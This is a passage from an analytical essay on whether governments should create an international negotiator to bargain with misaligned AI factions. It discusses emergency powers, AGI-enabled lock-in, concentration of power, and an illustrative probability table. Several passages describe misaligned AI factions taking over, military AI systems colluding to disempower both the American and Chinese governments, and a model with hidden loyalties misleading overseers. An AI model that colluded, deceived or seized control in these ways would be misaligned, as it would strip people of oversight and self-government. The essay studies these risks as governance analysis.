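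A deadline also does little to limit a ruler's power if the ruler controls the body that decides on renewal. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament for four years. The Nazis then banned every other party, and in 1937 a parliament they controlled renewed the act.

India's emergency, by contrast, ended with an election. From 1975, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had jailed opponents and censored the press. She called the vote in 1977, perhaps expecting to win, and left office when she lost. Soldiers and officials accepted the result.

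Famous cases can't show how often emergency powers become permanent, because people remember the worst abuses and forget the floods and strikes after which governments gave their powers back. Even with a complete count, it would be hard to tell whether emergency powers caused a democracy's decline, because a leader who is already dismantling a democracy has more reason to declare an emergency.

In all these cases, though, the ruler depended on other people to carry out orders. An expiry date protects the public if enough of those people would stop obeying once it passes.

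### Rulers who need fewer people

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes only for himself, argues that political power has always rested on the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. Advanced AI could remove the protection this gives the public. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers and police, and software could replace much of the bureaucracy. A state might then collect its revenue from data centres instead of from people's work, so it would no longer need a bargain with the public.

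Suppose the negotiator employs 10,000 inspectors and soldiers to prevent side deals. If 3,000 of them go home when its term ends, it can no longer watch every data centre. But if machines do 9,900 of those jobs, the negotiator's officers need the loyalty of only 100 people, whom they can choose carefully.

People could also lose control without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people, that need disappears. Leaders who resist replacing people lose out to those who don't, and companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion in their favour. Voters might keep the legal right to dismiss the negotiator long after they had lost the means to enforce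 it.

The argument also gives governments a reason to act together. Much of the pressure to automate comes from competition. Governments acting separately would find it harder to limit automation, because one that kept people in charge of its army might fear a neighbour that didn't. A common rule on how far to automate armies and ministries could reduce that fear.

In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the note on a single Western AGI project, suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems and building better AI tools for making sense of the world. With such tools, a ratifying assembly might quickly test the officers' claim that the talks had reached a dangerous stage. But if the assembly and the officers used the same model, a hidden loyalty in it could mislead the assembly too.

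### What permanent rule would require

Lukas Finnveden, who took part in the LessWrong discussion about deals with AI, had earlier co-written *AGI and Lock-in* with Riedel and Shulman (2022). They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goals for millions of years. They assume that AGI could do every relevant task at least as cheaply as a person, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would build such an institution.

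Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Later generations can argue about what a written constitution means in a new situation, but an institution with AGI could store and consult a whole artificial mind that understood the original intention. Digital error correction would keep the stored mind exact, and keeping copies in many places would protect it from local accidents.

The institution would then need workers who stayed faithful to those goals. Human officials also want safety, status and sex, so their interests differ from their employer's. Developers who understood AI well enough could design AI workers with fewer competing desires, test them in thousands of simulated temptations, and perhaps read their thoughts.

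Even a faithful AI might change its goals as it learned. To guard against this, the institution could restart an unused copy of the original system whenever it faced an important decision. It could also put the question to many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10% chance of having changed its goals, the chance that most of them had would be about 0.03%. Voting would not help if the same experience had changed all of them, so a very cautious institution might forbid whole lines of thought or stop technological progress.

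Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and his co-authors assume it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and watch people closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction or founding a rival power.

Past governments had none of these advantages. Some lost wars to foreign enemies, and Caplan noted that a world government would have no such enemies. Rulers also aged and died, and their successors sometimes had different ideas. AI systems need not age, but how much this matters is uncertain. Caplan thought succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.

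Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and defence are solid. They are less sure that people could align AI systems and keep their goals from drifting, though they know of no convincing objection. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could last by preventing almost all change.

"AGI and Lock-in" argues that an AGI-based institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the power to defend itself. Governments that created a negotiator with full powers would come close to meeting this condition from the first day.

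The technical condition is harder to meet. The officers would need AI systems that reliably did what they wanted, but Factions A and B would exist because developers had failed to build such systems. Until developers succeeded, an officer who tried to replace human soldiers with AI might end up serving the AI. The danger of permanent rule by the officers would grow later, if the negotiator held off the factions long enough for researchers to solve alignment. The officers might then control the first reliable AI systems just as the emergency that justified their powers was ending.

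Officers could also entrench themselves in stages, without having to decide to rule forever. An institution could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to prepare to last for centuries. Suppose each two-year renewal of the negotiator's term carried an independent 10% chance that its officers would become impossible to remove. The chance that this had happened would be about 41% after five renewals and about 65% after ten, even if every renewal had seemed reasonable.

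The same technology could protect a time limit. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. Governments that distrusted one another could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. Those systems could lock the negotiator's officers out of its weapons and records on the last day of its term. But governments could not safely rely on these systems until someone had solved alignment, so they would have to get through the first emergency without them.

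### How likely rule by a few people is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a rough estimate of 23% for the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate, published in November on LessWrong and in Forethought's newsletter, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It combines gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around it are wide.

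Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, a democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

The 23% estimate is a poor guide to the risk of creating an international negotiator, because neither of the largest routes involves one. It also assumes that AI systems obey, which rules out Factions A and B. Someone who expected superintelligence this century but gave people only a 40% chance of solving alignment would put the overall risk from these routes at about 9%.

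The reasoning about companies is still relevant. Unlike a company, which has a government above it, a full-powers negotiator would have no higher authority over it. The governments below it could stop it only if they had kept enough force of their own.

A negotiator might also make the two largest routes to rule by a few people harder. If its inspectors could enter any data centre, an autocracy or an ambitious president would struggle to build up a decisive lead in secret. Creating the negotiator could therefore raise or lower the total risk, depending partly on whether its inspectors answered to the same officers who negotiated with the factions.

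### Whether secure rulers would behave well

The officers might still rule kindly if they never left. In August 2026, two LessWrong users, cousin_it and Seth Herd, published a debate about what would happen if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. They had exchanged and revised their statements about ten times over a month and still disagreed.

cousin_it expects terrible outcomes, because rulers have usually treated people worse when those people had less power to object. King Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, which suggests that his character alone can't explain his cruelty. A ruler with advanced AI would not need people's labour, but cousin_it finds little comfort in that, since the early United States did not need the Native Americans either. Even a ruler who meant well might force a religion or an ideology on everyone. A wise AI adviser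 could object, but cousin_it thinks rulers want assistants that agree with them, and that constant agreement would gradually detach them from reality.

Herd answers that no past ruler was secure. Kings who lost power risked torture and death for themselves and their families, so they had strong reasons to be ruthless. Their advisers had reasons to lie. A Soviet regional party chief, for example, promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in later years.

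A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nobody to fear and could always ask it for the truth. Making everyone else rich would cost that ruler almost nothing. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that complete security would improve them over time. He gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good results if one powerful person controlled a superintelligence. He also gives a 1–10% chance that the person would be truly horrible, which he accepts would be a disaster. He says he is very uncertain and has found little earlier work on the question.

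cousin_it's examples don't separate the effects of power from the effects of greed. Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber and American settlers wanted land, so both cases fit Herd's view that rulers mostly mistreat people to get something from them. But Herd's own theory has never had a test, because nobody has held absolute power without fear of losing it. A happy, comfortable ruler might become a better person, or might never feel any need to.

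Other readers raised a similar doubt. One pointed out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control culture and opinion to be admired. Herd accepts the concern, but thinks the dictator could most easily win people's good opinion by giving them what they want.

A negotiator's officers would not meet Herd's conditions, because they would face two AI factions and many suspicious governments, and their own AI adviser might secretly serve Faction B. Herd says that competition for power makes people worse. His optimism could apply only after the officers had beaten the factions, silenced their human rivals and obtained a truly loyal AI. By then, years of emergency rule might have changed the officers, or people better at holding on to power might have replaced them.

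Succession would add to the risk. If each new ruler had an independent 5% chance of being horrible, the chance of at least one horrible ruler among ten would be about 40%. A horrible ruler who became impossible to remove would cancel the benefits of the good ones. Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than one person, because its other members could outweigh a sadist. That favours a committee of officers over a single chief negotiator, provided no member can push out the rest.

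Herd prefers this concentration of power to giving everyone AI that could invent new weapons or build even stronger AI. He doubts defenders could stop every new kind of attack without watching everybody, which would concentrate power again. cousin_it expects defences to improve along with weapons, so if someone made a virus in a basement, someone else's AI could find a cure. Both would rather not build such powerful AI, or build AI that cares about people in general instead of obeying its owner.

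### Comparing permanent losses

A misaligned AI faction that took over could be at least as hard to remove as a human ruler. It could copy itself, suppress its rivals and watch the survivors, and it would not first have to find loyal AI soldiers.

In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes people will do better, but still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. His estimate can't be compared directly with the 23%, because he assumes hasty development, while the 23% assumes that people have solved alignment. He also doesn't estimate what would happen if governments bargained with AI separately.

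Separate governments might all lose power at once. Each country's army may come to depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run armies. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. A negotiator whose forces ran on AI would have a similar weakness, and a misaligned system that controlled those forces might not need another system's help to disempower the negotiator.

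This example uses invented probabilities to compare the two kinds of permanent loss. If a faction captures the negotiator and rules through it, that counts as an AI takeover. The last three columns show the total expected loss on a scale where a guaranteed AI takeover is 100. The columns use different assumptions about how bad permanent human rule would be.

| Arrangement | Chance of permanent AI takeover | Chance of permanent rule by a few people | Loss if human rule is a tenth as bad as takeover | Loss if both are equally bad | Loss if human rule is 1.5 times as bad |
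|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate governments | 30% | 5% | 30.5 | 35 | 37.5 |
| Ratified negotiator | 24% | 7% | 24.7 | 31 | 34.5 |
| Full-powers negotiator | 20% | 12% | 21.2 | 32 | 38 |

Someone who shared Herd's optimism might use the column in which human rule is a tenth as bad, and would choose the full-powers negotiator. Someone closer to cousin_it's view might treat the two losses as equal, which makes the ratified negotiator slightly better. Human rule could even be the worse loss if a cruel ruler kept people alive to suffer and an AI would have killed them. The full-powers negotiator is the worst choice in that column.

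The ranking also depends on how much unity reduces the chance of an AI takeover. If a full-powers negotiator lowered that chance only from 30% to 28%, it would be preferable to separate governments only for someone who thought permanent human rule was less than about 0.29 times as bad as an AI takeover. If a faction could easily capture the negotiator, creating one might increase the chance of a takeover, in which case nobody who dislikes both outcomes would want one.

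Neither loss is certain to be permanent. Officers who seized power before anyone had solved alignment would still need human engineers, soldiers and suppliers, who could turn against them. An AI faction that had won would probably give people fewer chances to take power back. If people had a 50% chance of removing the officers, the full-powers negotiator's 12% risk from officers would fall to 6%. Its expected loss would then be 26 if the two outcomes were equally bad, compared with 31 for the ratified negotiator, although people would also have a better chance of removing a ratified negotiator's officers.

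Governments that hand their soldiers and inspectors to a single negotiator may never get them back, while governments that bargain separately can still unite later, as long as no faction has taken over or stopped needing them. Governments could agree on a common rule now and keep their own forces until a stronger body was clearly necessary. But if Faction A needed only a month to become unstoppable, they would have to decide whether to create that body before they had much evidence that the faction was dangerous.
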